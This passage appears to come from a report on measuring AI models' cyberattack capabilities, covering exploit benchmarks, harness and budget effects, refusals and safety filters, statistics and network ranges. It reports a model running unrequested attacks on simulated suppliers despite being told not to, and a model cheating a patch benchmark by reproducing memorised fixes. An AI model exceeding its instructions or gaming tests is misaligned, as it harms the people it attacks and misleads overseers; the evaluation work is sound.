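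Mythos was no longer the best choice after accounting for estimated cost. Anthropic had said it would cost five times as much as an Opus model, and Ziegler found that an agent with a cheaper model could run longer and do better for less money. This conclusion suits XBOW, which switches between models, but it is still reasonable. It matters for risk estimates because attackers don't need the best model if they can run a cheaper one several times.

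*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested the same idea in July on 39 of Cybench's hacking puzzles, giving each model three runs per puzzle and up to $2.10 per run. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% at $1.16 per solved puzzle. The cheap model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% at $1.45, and Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% at $3.18.

DeepSeek made an average of 145 tool calls per run, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, and some of its successful runs took more than 800 calls. A cap of 50 calls would have hidden much of DeepSeek's ability while hardly affecting the other models.

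*Beyond Success Rate* also rescored its existing runs, counting any that cost more than $0.80 as a failure. This is nearly as good as rerunning the experiment with a $0.80 cap, because the agents didn't know their budget and so couldn't have adjusted to it. Spending above $0.80 added 18.8 percentage points to the success rate of Opus 4.8 and 10.3 to DeepSeek's, but only 2.6 to GPT-5.5's. A cap that low would have made GPT-5.5's lead over both look larger.

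Extra money seemed to help much less in defensive work. Kassianik and colleagues had agents answer 31 questions about simulated attacks by searching a company's security logs. Doubling DeepSeek's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The researchers suggest that defenders benefit more from choosing the right searches than from running more.

The evidence for this is thin. The agents had a 250-message limit, which DeepSeek hit in 14 of 93 runs at the higher spending cap, up from 8 at the lower one, so some runs couldn't use the extra money. The questions are also old and public. GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points without the logs or any other tool, which leaves less room for a larger budget to make a difference.

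### Telling refusal and early stopping from inability

Developers' two main safeguards are training a model to refuse dangerous requests and running separate filters that block such requests or the answers to them. Evaluators switch off the filters for capability tests to find out what the model could do if the safeguards failed or an attacker got around them. With the filters on, a low score may be due more to the filters than to the limits of the model's ability.

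Wang and colleagues used access programs in which OpenAI and Anthropic lift these filters for approved researchers. They then turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5. The filters blocked 88.2% of runs before the agent had used a tool. The remaining runs averaged 4.4 requests to the model, and none got past initial exploration. This is good evidence that the filters stop undisguised requests for an exploit. But the researchers used their ordinary instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the filters would work against someone who hides their purpose.

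Kassianik and colleagues show how badly refusals can distort a ranking. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 puzzle runs and scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%, so it solved all 11 of the others. It might not have solved the puzzles it refused, but the 9.4% does not measure its hacking skill.

Sol refused nine tenths of the puzzles, and because a refusal costs almost nothing, it had the lowest cost per solved puzzle, $0.42. A buyer who compared models only on that figure would choose Sol despite its refusals.

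Early stopping is harder to classify. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and captured a flag on 23%, so at least 40% of its runs ended early without a flag. More time wouldn't have helped those runs, but a reminder to continue might have if the bug was exploitable.

Evaluators can show these differences by recording how each failed run ended. A run that uses its whole budget without making progress is better evidence that the agent can't do the task than one that ends in a refusal or a lost connection. Even then, the result applies only to the harness and tools the agent had.

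### Does a score set a lower bound?

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 did about as well as the older o3 on hacking puzzles and could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. XBOW then put GPT-5 into its own agent. De Moor and Ziegler report that the agent's performance more than doubled on some measures and that it broke into nearly twice as many real targets as before in the same amount of time. On XBOW's internal benchmark the increase was smaller, from 55% with a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini to 79% with GPT-5.

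De Moor and Ziegler credit their platform with bringing out ability that OpenAI's tests had missed. They didn't test this directly by running GPT-5 with and without the platform on the same tasks. They changed the model and kept the platform, while OpenAI used different tasks and a different point of comparison. But XBOW had found o3 of little use, so it did see a large improvement where OpenAI saw almost none. The platform and the choice of tasks are both plausible reasons for the difference.

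OpenAI warned that its results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability". A real success shows that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator used poor tools or stopped too soon. AISI likewise treats any score that is still rising at the budget cap as a lower bound.

This argument holds only if the successes are real. A memorized solution or a mistake by the judge can raise a score above the model's actual capability. A score measured with defenses off also doesn't set a lower bound on what the model can do with them on.

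A more serious objection is that heavy elicitation measures the harness. XBOW's agent includes attack tools designed by security experts and a coordinator that directs a team of specialized agents, so some of the skill behind its successes belongs to the people who built it. Similarly, Lee and Brumley keep coaching out of their main results because it mixes the ability to write exploits with the willingness to follow instructions. AISI admits that it cannot say exactly how much of its own results comes from the harness rather than the model.

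The objection is a good reason to use one plain harness when ranking models, but such a harness isn't neutral. ExploitBench's harness cuts tool output to 2,000 characters and stops any command after 60 seconds, and some models will cope with these limits better than others.

To judge how dangerous a model is, evaluators should use the best harness they can get. An attacker doesn't care whether an exploit works because of the model or the harness, and anyone with access to GPT-5.5 could also use Codex. If success depends on tools that only a few expert teams have, evaluators should report that, because the immediate danger then comes from those teams.

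The best way to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness is to vary one at a time. On ExploitBench, changing the harness let GPT-5.5 achieve arbitrary code execution (ACE) on only one or two more bugs. It still did far worse than Mythos in the plain harness, so the choice of model clearly mattered more there.

If every score is treated as only a lower bound, no result can reassure anyone. When a model's score stays flat as the budget grows, in several good harnesses, that is reasonable evidence that the model is near its limit. Opus 4.6's results were flat from 30 minutes to six hours, but this is only partial evidence because they come from one harness.

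### What every report should disclose

AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. Readers need several other settings as well:

- The exact model version and reasoning setting, the account's level of access, and which safeguards were on.
- The harness and its version, the full instructions, any reminders, and any changes made for one model only.
- The tools, network access and hardware, the method for shortening long histories, and any limits on single commands or responses.
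- Every cap that could end a run, what counts toward it, and how often each model reached it.
- The number of runs per task and submissions per run, and whether the score is an average or a best-of-k.
- The time, tokens and money spent on failures as well as successes, with the prices used.
- Scores at several budgets, so that readers can see whether the model was still improving at the cap.
- The number of failed runs that ended in a refusal, a voluntary stop, an exhausted budget or a technical fault.

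## Working out what a score on a few dozen tasks can show

A score on 41 bugs is a rough estimate even if the evaluators disclose every setting and make no mistakes. On another 41 bugs of the same kind, Mythos Preview might have reached ACE on 14 or 22 instead of 18. A few formulas show how large this uncertainty is.

### From a score to a range

A model's true rate is the share of tasks it would solve if it could attempt an unlimited number like those in the benchmark. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests.

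The textbook 95% confidence interval for a success rate p observed on n tasks is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It works badly on small suites. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true rates and found that, with 100 questions, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives a model that fails every task an interval from 0% to 0%, as if its true rate were known exactly.

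They recommend the Wilson interval instead:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The center of the interval is the success rate after adding about two successes and two failures to the results, which keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width when a model solves every task or none.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
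| Mythos Preview, ExploitBench, 18 of 41 | 44% | 30% to 59% |
| Mythos Preview, ExploitGym, 157 of 898 | 17% | 15% to 20% |
| GPT-5.5, ExploitGym, 120 of 898 | 13% | 11% to 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ExploitBench, 41 of 41 | 100% | 91% to 100% |

ExploitGym's intervals are narrower mainly because it has more tasks. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving ExploitBench's interval would take four times as many bugs, or about 164.

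With hundreds of tasks and a success rate that isn't close to 0% or 100%, the choice of method for calculating a confidence interval hardly matters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 300 cases, where the textbook interval is 84.3% to 91.7% and Wilson's is 83.8% to 91.2%.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which assumes at first that every possible true rate is equally likely, then updates on the results. It gives nearly the same ranges for the scores above. Its advantage is that, given that assumption, it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate. Many people wrongly think a confidence interval means this.

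### What zero successes can rule out

GPT-5.5 reached ACE on 0 of 41 bugs in ExploitBench's main test. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 41 failures would be (1 − p)^41. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 7%, so a true rate of up to 7% is plausible. When a model fails every task, dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives roughly this upper limit.

This is a one-sided bound, which suits the question of how high the rate could be. The two-sided Wilson interval is slightly more conservative, with an upper limit of 8.6%. Published bounds use both conventions. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, gives a two-sided upper limit of 5.6% for 0 of 65.

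A 7% success rate could matter a great deal, because an attacker with 100 similar bugs could expect to exploit about seven of them. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 straight failures.

Pooling the results of all eight public models, 0 of 328, doesn't justify lowering the bound to just below 1%, because they all attempted the same 41 bugs. If those bugs are unusually hard, all eight models would fail together, so testing more models doesn't substitute for testing more bugs. The bound also applies only to the setup tested, and GPT-5.5 reached ACE on one of these bugs when it ran in Codex.

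### Several attempts at each task

If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 30% chance per attempt becomes about 66% over three attempts and 97% over ten.

The formula applies to a single task and exaggerates the result when used on a suite's average. In ExploitBench, Mythos gained a primitive outside the V8 sandbox in one third of its 123 uncoached runs, three on each of 41 bugs. From that average, the formula predicts at least one success on 70% of the bugs, or about 29. Lee and Brumley report 21, or 51%.

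The prediction is too high because the bugs aren't equally difficult. Suppose a model always succeeds on one third of the bugs and never on the others. Its success rate per run is 33%, and its best-of-three score is also 33%, because the extra runs solve no new bugs. To predict a best-of-k score, an evaluator has to apply the formula to each bug separately and then average the results.

This requires more than one run per bug, and ideally more than k. Lee and Brumley collected five runs per bug for Anthropic's models but counted only three in the main results, because the other developers' models had three. That was fair, since best-of-five would have given Anthropic's models extra chances. They could also have averaged the best-of-three score over all ten ways of choosing three of the five runs, which would have depended less on luck.

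Best-of-k is a suitable measure of risk when an attacker can retry cheaply and in private, and can tell when an attempt has worked. An attacker developing a browser exploit can do this by testing it on her own copy of the browser. The per-attempt rate is better when a failed attempt has consequences, such as crashing the victim's server and alerting the security team. It is also better for estimating the cost of a success.

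Repeated runs should not count as extra tasks when an evaluator calculates an interval. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of language models playing games, compared intervals that treated repeated trials of the same situation as independent with intervals that allowed for the repetition. For individual models, the latter were a median of 4.1 times wider. ExploitBench's intervals should be based on its 41 bugs, not its 123 runs.

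### Odds, and gains near the ceiling

The odds of success are the hits divided by the misses. XBOW's miss rates of 40% for GPT-5 and 10% for GPT-5.5 correspond to odds of 1.5 (60 hits for every 40 misses) and 9 (90 for every 10). The odds are six times as high for GPT-5.5, but it is only one and a half times as likely to succeed.

Odds make gains near 100% easier to see, which is useful when each failure matters. If a company relies on a model to check its software for exploitable flaws, raising the share of flaws the model finds from 98% to 99% halves the number it misses and increases the odds from 49:1 to 99:1.

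However, odds become unstable near the ceiling. On a suite of 41 tasks, 39 successes give odds of 19.5, 40 give odds of 40, and 41 give no finite odds because there are no misses to divide by. A single lucky run or one broken task can double the figure. The Wilson interval for 39 of 41 corresponds to odds from about 5 to 73. Reports on small suites should give odds near the ceiling with their interval and the raw counts.

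### Weighting tasks by difficulty

Item response theory also uses odds, and it estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* describes how psychologists developed it to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test. In its simplest version, the odds that a model solves a task are e^(ability − difficulty), so one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds on every task by about 2.7.

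Item response theory is most useful when models have attempted different tasks. For example, Anthropic's version of ExploitGym has 29 fewer tasks than the original, and the method could account for the difficulty of the missing tasks, given results for each task.

In the simplest version of item response theory, two models that attempt the same tasks and solve the same number get the same ability estimate, even if one solved harder tasks. More complex versions give extra weight to tasks that clearly separate strong models from weak ones, which aren't necessarily the hardest. Tasks that every model solves, or that none does, don't help show which model is better. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that evaluators often cite this theory to justify choosing tasks of medium difficulty.

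Exploit benchmarks don't yet provide much data for these estimates. In ExploitGym's two-hour runs, 708 of the 898 tasks were not solved by any of the seven models, and no statistical method can distinguish the hard tasks from the impossible ones using those results. Stanford AIMS Lab also points out that an agent's estimated ability is partly due to its harness.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, applies a related family of methods called generalized linear mixed models to 22 language models. These methods can also separate variation between tasks from variation between attempts at the same task. For example, one model might solve 44% of bugs every time and never solve the rest, while another has a 44% chance on every bug. They would get about the same score per attempt,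 but only the second would gain from retries. Distinguishing them requires more than one attempt per task, and ExploitGym makes only one.

The NIST methods also test difficulty labels. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, reports that question writers' difficulty ratings for a set of science questions were only weakly related to the difficulty estimated from the models' answers. XBOW's public set seems to have the same problem. The NIST methods give narrower intervals than simple averages but rely on more assumptions, so evaluators should publish the simple averages too.

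### Comparing two models on the same tasks

The results on ExploitGym may still show whether Mythos or GPT-5.5 is better, even though their intervals overlap slightly (15% to 20% and 11% to 16%). Both models attempted the same tasks, and separate intervals don't account for this.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes McNemar's test as the standard method for paired pass/fail results. It leaves out the 91 tasks that both models solved and the 712 that neither did. Of the remaining 95, Mythos solved 66 and GPT-5.5 solved 29. (These counts are higher than the 56 and 26 that each solved alone, because weaker models also solved 13 of the tasks.)

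If the two models were equally good, each of the 95 tasks would be like a coin toss, and the expected split would be 47.5 each. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the total:

(66 − 29)² / (66 + 29) = 14.4

A test statistic above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 66 to 29 would occur by chance about 0.02% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation for Mythos's lead. Its success rate was 4.1 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 6.2 points. Ignoring the pairing widens the interval to 0.8 to 7.5 points. The test doesn't show what caused the lead, and the extra instructions Mythos reportedly received may have contributed.

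Other differences between these two models are less certain. Mythos captured 226 flags (the secret strings) and GPT-5.5 captured 210. Wang and colleagues report how many tasks both models succeeded on, but not how many flags both captured. Mythos's lead of 16 flags would pass the test only if both models captured flags on at least 185 of the same tasks. That seems unlikely, since both succeeded on only 91 of the same tasks.

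GPT-5.5 solved 22 Linux kernel tasks to Mythos's 12, but how strongly this suggests a real difference also depends on how many tasks both models solved, which the paper doesn't report. If GPT-5.5 solved all 12 of Mythos's tasks and 10 more, a split that uneven would happen by chance only 0.2% of the time. If the models solved none of the same tasks, the figure would be 12%. The kernel is also one of three groups of tasks, and comparing the models on three groups makes it more likely that at least one will show a surprising difference by chance.

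A comparison is paired only if both models faced the same tasks in the same form. For example, *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports acceptance rates of 21.4% for Gemini and 9.5% for each of two rivals, but finds no detectable difference on the 70 prompts that all three had in common. For each pair of agents, the shared prompts on which their results differed were evenly split between the two. If the split was exact, each pair did equally well on the shared prompts, and Gemini's lead came from the prompts that the three did not all share.

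Small suites can detect only large differences, even with pairing. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming in a game engine, gave each model 16 attempts at each of 84 tasks. For a typical pair of models, the smallest gap it could reliably detect was 9.2 percentage points with pairing and 18.3 without. With 41 tasks of similar variation, the paired figure would be roughly 13 points, and fewer attempts per task would raise it. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) likewise finds that close ranks on public leaderboards often don't establish a winner.

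Evaluators can also reduce the effect of luck by repeating the whole test. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) approximates the number of repetitions needed for each of the two setups being compared as 16 × sd²/gap², where sd is the standard deviation of the score across repetitions and gap is the difference between the two setups' scores. On ExploitBench, Mythos reached ACE on 18 bugs without coaching and 16 with it. If the standard deviation of its best-of-three count were two bugs, confirming that two-bug gap would take 16 repetitions with coaching and 16 without. These would cost nearly $1 million at the average costs that Lee and Brumley report.

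### What the tasks are a sample of

All of these intervals depend on what the tasks are taken to represent. Keller and colleagues distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Mythos's benchmark accuracy on these 41 bugs is uncertain only because results vary between runs, since the choice of bugs is fixed. The interval of 30% to 59% is for generalized accuracy. According to NIST, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

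For the second question, the formulas assume that the tasks are an independent random sample from a defined population. Neither exploit benchmark uses such a sample. Lee and Brumley used V8 bugs that developers had already patched, and Wang and colleagues kept only bugs they could reproduce. The intervals are still useful, but they describe a hypothetical population of bugs that passed the same filters.

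The tasks are probably not independent either. ExploitGym's 520 tasks on ordinary programs come from 161 projects, and a model that understands one FFmpeg bug may find the next one easier. Related tasks provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, so the usual correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tasks in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group.

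With 3.2 tasks per project and an r of 0.2, the 520 tasks would be equivalent to about 360 independent ones. If ExploitBench's bugs fell into groups of ten with an r of only 0.1, the 41 bugs would be equivalent to about 22, and the interval for Mythos would widen to between 26% and 64%. Both values of r are illustrative because neither paper reports one. The real effect could be small, because *OpenGameEval* measured the correlation within its groups and found practically none. But on ExploitBench, bug type clearly affected how well the public models did, so some correlation is likely.

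This correction is unreliable on small samples. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, standard errors adjusted for clusters still gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals of the right width at every sample size. Others can try such methods if evaluators publish each task's result and group.

No correction can account for kinds of target that the benchmark never sampled. *Sampling error* comes from which tasks happened to end up in the suite, and it shrinks as the suite grows. *Missing coverage* is the absence of whole kinds of task, and adding more tasks of the existing kinds doesn't reduce it. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) makes a similar distinction for its own results. Its standard errors measure how much the score depends on the mix of task families in a fixed pool, not how the agents would do on new families.

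An interval can be misleading outside the population it was computed for, as the two benchmarks' results on V8 show. With V8's defenses on, the Wilson interval for Mythos is 30% to 59% on ExploitBench and 6% to 14% on ExploitGym. The intervals don't overlap because neither accounts for the differences in how the benchmarks chose bugs and counted attempts.

An interval should therefore come with a description of its population, such as "known V8 bugs, with the patch supplied". ExploitGym's interval of 15% to 20% covers reproducible bugs in open-source programs, in V8 and in Linux, with the listed defenses off. Wang and colleagues say they left out Windows, iOS and Android, among other targets, so the true rate on any of these three could be far outside that range.

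## Finding which abilities a test suite leaves out

The intervals in the previous section apply only to tasks like those in the suite. To see what lies outside it, an evaluator needs a list of the abilities an attack requires, and she should write it before she looks at the tasks. Suite coverage is the share of those abilities, and of the possible targets, that the tasks test. (It is not the same as the code coverage that ExploitBench's grader records.)

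Security specialists already have such lists. The Cyberattack Chain, from the defense company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven stages. The attacker studies the target, prepares a weapon, delivers it, exploits a flaw, installs something to keep her access, controls it remotely, and carries out her goal. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used this chain in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* to look for gaps in AI testing. After analyzing over 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks, they concluded that evaluators pay a lot of attention to exploitation but often overlook reconnaissance (studying the target), evasion (avoiding detection) and persistence (keeping access).

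### A procedure for reading the gaps

A simplified version of their method has four steps.

1. List the stages of the attack and the kinds of target it could hit. Add abilities that matter at every stage, such as succeeding reliably and judging which actions are safe. If the suite is also meant to inform defenders, add the ability to repair flaws.
2. For each suite, mark an ability as tested only if an agent without it would score lower.
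3. Look for abilities that no suite tests, and for suites that repeat each other.
4. Decide which gaps matter for the question at hand.

The rule in step 2 excludes bug finding from the abilities ExploitBench tests, because ExploitBench gives the agent the patch, and an agent that is bad at finding bugs scores no lower. The rule also excludes stages that agents never reach. AISI built a simulated network called Cooling Tower to test attacks on industrial equipment. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview failed there in April 2026 because it got stuck among the ordinary office systems. As AISI points out, this failure doesn't show how well it attacks industrial equipment.

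For step 4, Rodriguez and colleagues use records of past breaches and expert estimates to look for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, money or skill from attackers. A gap at a bottleneck is serious because a model that removes the bottleneck reduces the resources needed for the whole attack.

A safety framework can also help identify abilities that a test suite leaves out. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can meet the Critical threshold either by building zero-day exploits or by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Scores on single bugs cannot show whether a model can do the second.

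The table applies the procedure to the two exploit benchmarks, XBOW's public and internal sets, and two of AISI's network ranges, The Last Ones and the newer Zero Energy. "Chaining" means combining several partial successes into one attack.

| Ability | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | XBOW's web sets | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | No, the agent gets the patch | No, the agent gets a crashing input | Yes | Yes, along a planted route | Yes, with no planted route |
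| Exploitation | Yes, in 16 flags | Yes, pass or fail | Yes, for web flaws | Yes, in some steps | Yes |
| Chaining | Within one program | Within one program | Rarely | Yes, across 32 steps | Yes |
| Movement through a network | No | No | No | Yes | Partly, because of a setup error |
| Stealth | No | No | No | No | Barely, against automatic protection only |
| Reliability | Three runs per bug | One run per task | Depends on the tester | Ten runs of one network | Twelve runs of one network |
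| Judgment | No | No | No, XBOW tests it separately | No | No |
| Defense | No | No | No | No | No |
| Kinds of target | V8 | Ordinary programs, V8, Linux kernel | Web applications | Small company network | Small Windows company network |

ExploitBench and ExploitGym test nearly the same abilities. Using both covers more kinds of target than using one, but still leaves discovery and movement untested. An evaluator who already uses one would fill more gaps by adding a network range than by adding the other benchmark. However, a range is a single network, so ten runs measure how reliably a model attacks that network but give little evidence of how it would do on another.

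None of the five columns covers phones, cloud services or industrial equipment. The rows for stealth, judgment and defense are almost empty, though other tests exist for all three.

Testing each ability separately still wouldn't test a whole attack. If an agent completed each of 32 steps 97% of the time and could never retry, it would complete all 32 only 38% of the time. Real agents can usually retry, but they can also lose track of a long plan, a failure that short tasks don't reveal.

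### Uneven profiles

A model can be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, and that all of them were real. But Opus 4.6 turned bugs it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. These figures count successful attempts rather than different bugs, but the gap is far too large to be luck, and a test of discovery alone would have missed it.

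Mythos has the same weakness on harder targets. It found a flaw in software that runs virtual machines. The flaw could let an attacker inside one of those machines write to the host computer's memory, but Mythos couldn't produce a working exploit.

Stealth is another weak spot. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and vulnerability research, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored only 52% on evasion, which means avoiding detection, practically the same as Sol's 51%.

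XBOW has to know whether a script is safe before its agents run it against a customer's website. It tests models' judgment of this on borderline cases that its staff labeled by hand. Ziegler reports that Mythos Preview judged 77.8% of these cases correctly, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview had beaten Opus 4.6 at finding flaws on XBOW's internal set. The small model Haiku 4.5 got 90.1%, but XBOW had tuned the instructions for Haiku, so Ziegler considers Opus the fairer comparison.

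The 3.4-point gap is suggestive at best. If the two results were independent, XBOW would need about 1,100 cases to rule out chance, and Ziegler says only that the set is large. In his account of the errors, some scripts broke the spirit of the safety rules but not their wording, and Mythos tended to go by the wording. More precise rules would probably recover some of the lost points. Without them, an agent could damage a customer's site while technically following its instructions.

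Mythos also had trouble judging findings. It was better than many earlier models at rejecting false alarms, but it sometimes dismissed real vulnerabilities because the evidence didn't meet its formal criteria. Ziegler adds that it tends to overstate how much its findings matter in practice. But Carlini and colleagues report that outside experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. The two accounts are compatible because Anthropic sent the experts only the findings it considered most severe, and a flaw can be severe in general but matter little on a particular site.

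The ability to judge which actions are safe is different from inclination, which is what a model does when nobody has asked it to attack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI reported in September 2026 that Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, completed an unrequested attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Signs that the environment was simulated may have affected Astra's behavior.

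The software security company Endor Labs tests agents' defensive ability by having them repair vulnerable code. *Claude Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026) describes 200 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The agent has to change the code to remove the vulnerability without breaking the program. One group of tests checks the program's normal functions, and another checks its security.

Fable 5, running in Anthropic's own harness, passed the functional tests on 59.8% of tasks but the security tests on only 19.0%. Many of its patches therefore left a program that worked but failed the security tests. These results put Fable 5 in the middle of Endor Labs' leaderboard, so the low percentage mostly reflects how hard the tasks are for every model. The rank is more informative, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 with strong results on attack tests, yet it was only average at secure repairs.

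The 19.0% has errors in both directions. Fifteen runs hit the 40-minute limit, and only two of those passed the security tests, so more time could have added at most 13 successes, or about 6.5 percentage points. Some security tests are also so closely tied to the original developers' fix that a different but correct fix would fail them. Endor Labs excludes tasks where it has found this problem.

Endor Labs confirmed cheating on 38 tasks, and in 33 of them the model had reproduced a fix from its training data. One patch matched 34 lines of the original exactly, including the comments. Any cheating that Endor Labs missed would make the score too high.

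Even a genuine pass doesn't prove the code is secure. In one task, a small compressed message could expand enough to overwhelm the program. Fable 5 limited the size of the compressed message and passed. The project's developers had once released the same fix, but later had to strengthen it because a message under the limit could still expand too much.

Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both exploiting and patching vulnerabilities. That may be true, but Endor Labs' results are a good reason not to assume the two abilities improve at the same rate.

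### What network ranges revealed

In The Last Ones, the agent has to steal data from a protected database inside a simulated company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones. The agent has to explore the network, steal credentials, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar programs operate.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

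Ten runs are too few to show that the completion rate on The Last Ones really doubled, but the first completions of Cooling Tower make it more likely that the improvement is real. AISI warns that capabilities can jump without a new model release, so evaluators should record which checkpoint they tested.

GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. ExploitBench's main test, in which only Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution, might on its own have led a reader to greatly underestimate GPT-5.5's ability to take over a company network. An attacker in a weakly defended network may not need a browser exploit if she can steal a password.

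The Last Ones is easier to attack than many real networks. Agents start with access to the network, face no active defenders or defensive tools, and aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once given access, and that the test doesn't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

AISI built Zero Energy to be harder. It has three separately managed groups of Windows systems, for the company's general business, its administrators and its researchers. The agent has to gain administrative control of the research systems without any hints about how to do it. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short by a technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.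 Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI to respond to an attack. AISI also turned off some Windows defenses, including one that protects stored credentials, because they didn't work well in the simulation. The network had no cloud services, which most organizations rely on, and its patches dated from before September 2026.

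A mistake in the router's settings also let the agents reach protected internal servers without first taking over the outward-facing machines, so Zero Energy didn't test that first break-in as intended. AISI plans to fix the isolation and to test agents from one starting point outside the network and one inside.

Some of the simplifications may have made the attack harder. Zero Energy had no neglected old systems, which are often the weakest part of a real network, and no employees to deceive. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

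The results also seem to conflict with Irregular's, which included no successful attacks by Astra on "fully hardened targets", but the two organizations tested different systems. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning either, so a list of the defenses that were switched on is more useful than the label.

### What Anthropic's study of patches revealed

Exploit benchmarks usually come with source code, and neither ExploitBench nor ExploitGym includes Windows. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn a newly released patch into an attack on people who hadn't installed it yet, using both open-source Firefox and the closed-source Windows kernel.

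For Firefox, the agent received the code changes from 18 security patches, without the developers' tests. It first had to write an input that crashed only the unpatched version. In a separate test, it started with a crashing input and had to get its own code to run. For 21 Windows vulnerabilities, it received the compiled program from before and after the patch, along with Microsoft's public description. It had to crash the system and then go from an ordinary user account to full control. Each model had three attempts at each stage.

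| Model | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 and Mythos have fairly similar results on crashes but very different results on exploits. In some Windows runs, Opus 4.8 gained several of the primitives it needed, but it never combined them into a complete attack. Mythos produced eight Windows exploits at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

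Xiao and colleagues also measured reliability more thoroughly than the benchmarks do, though only for crashes. They gave three models 50 attempts at each of the 18 Firefox patches. Mythos succeeded every time on seven patches, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. For comparison, Lee and Brumley found that when a model gained a primitive inside the V8 sandbox in any of its ExploitBench runs, it typically did so in about 60% to 80% of them.

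Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows vulnerabilities as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos caused a crash with 13 of them, which Xiao and colleagues present as a reason to revise the ratings. Crashes are weak evidence that the ratings are wrong, because a bug can crash a system and still be useless for gaining control. Mythos also gained full control through a flaw with the lowest rating, "Exploitation Unlikely", which is stronger evidence.

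This study also leaves out much of a real attack. The Firefox tests used only the JavaScript engine, not the whole browser. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. The researchers also set up the test system to crash immediately after a memory error, which makes bugs easier to study. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would also have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

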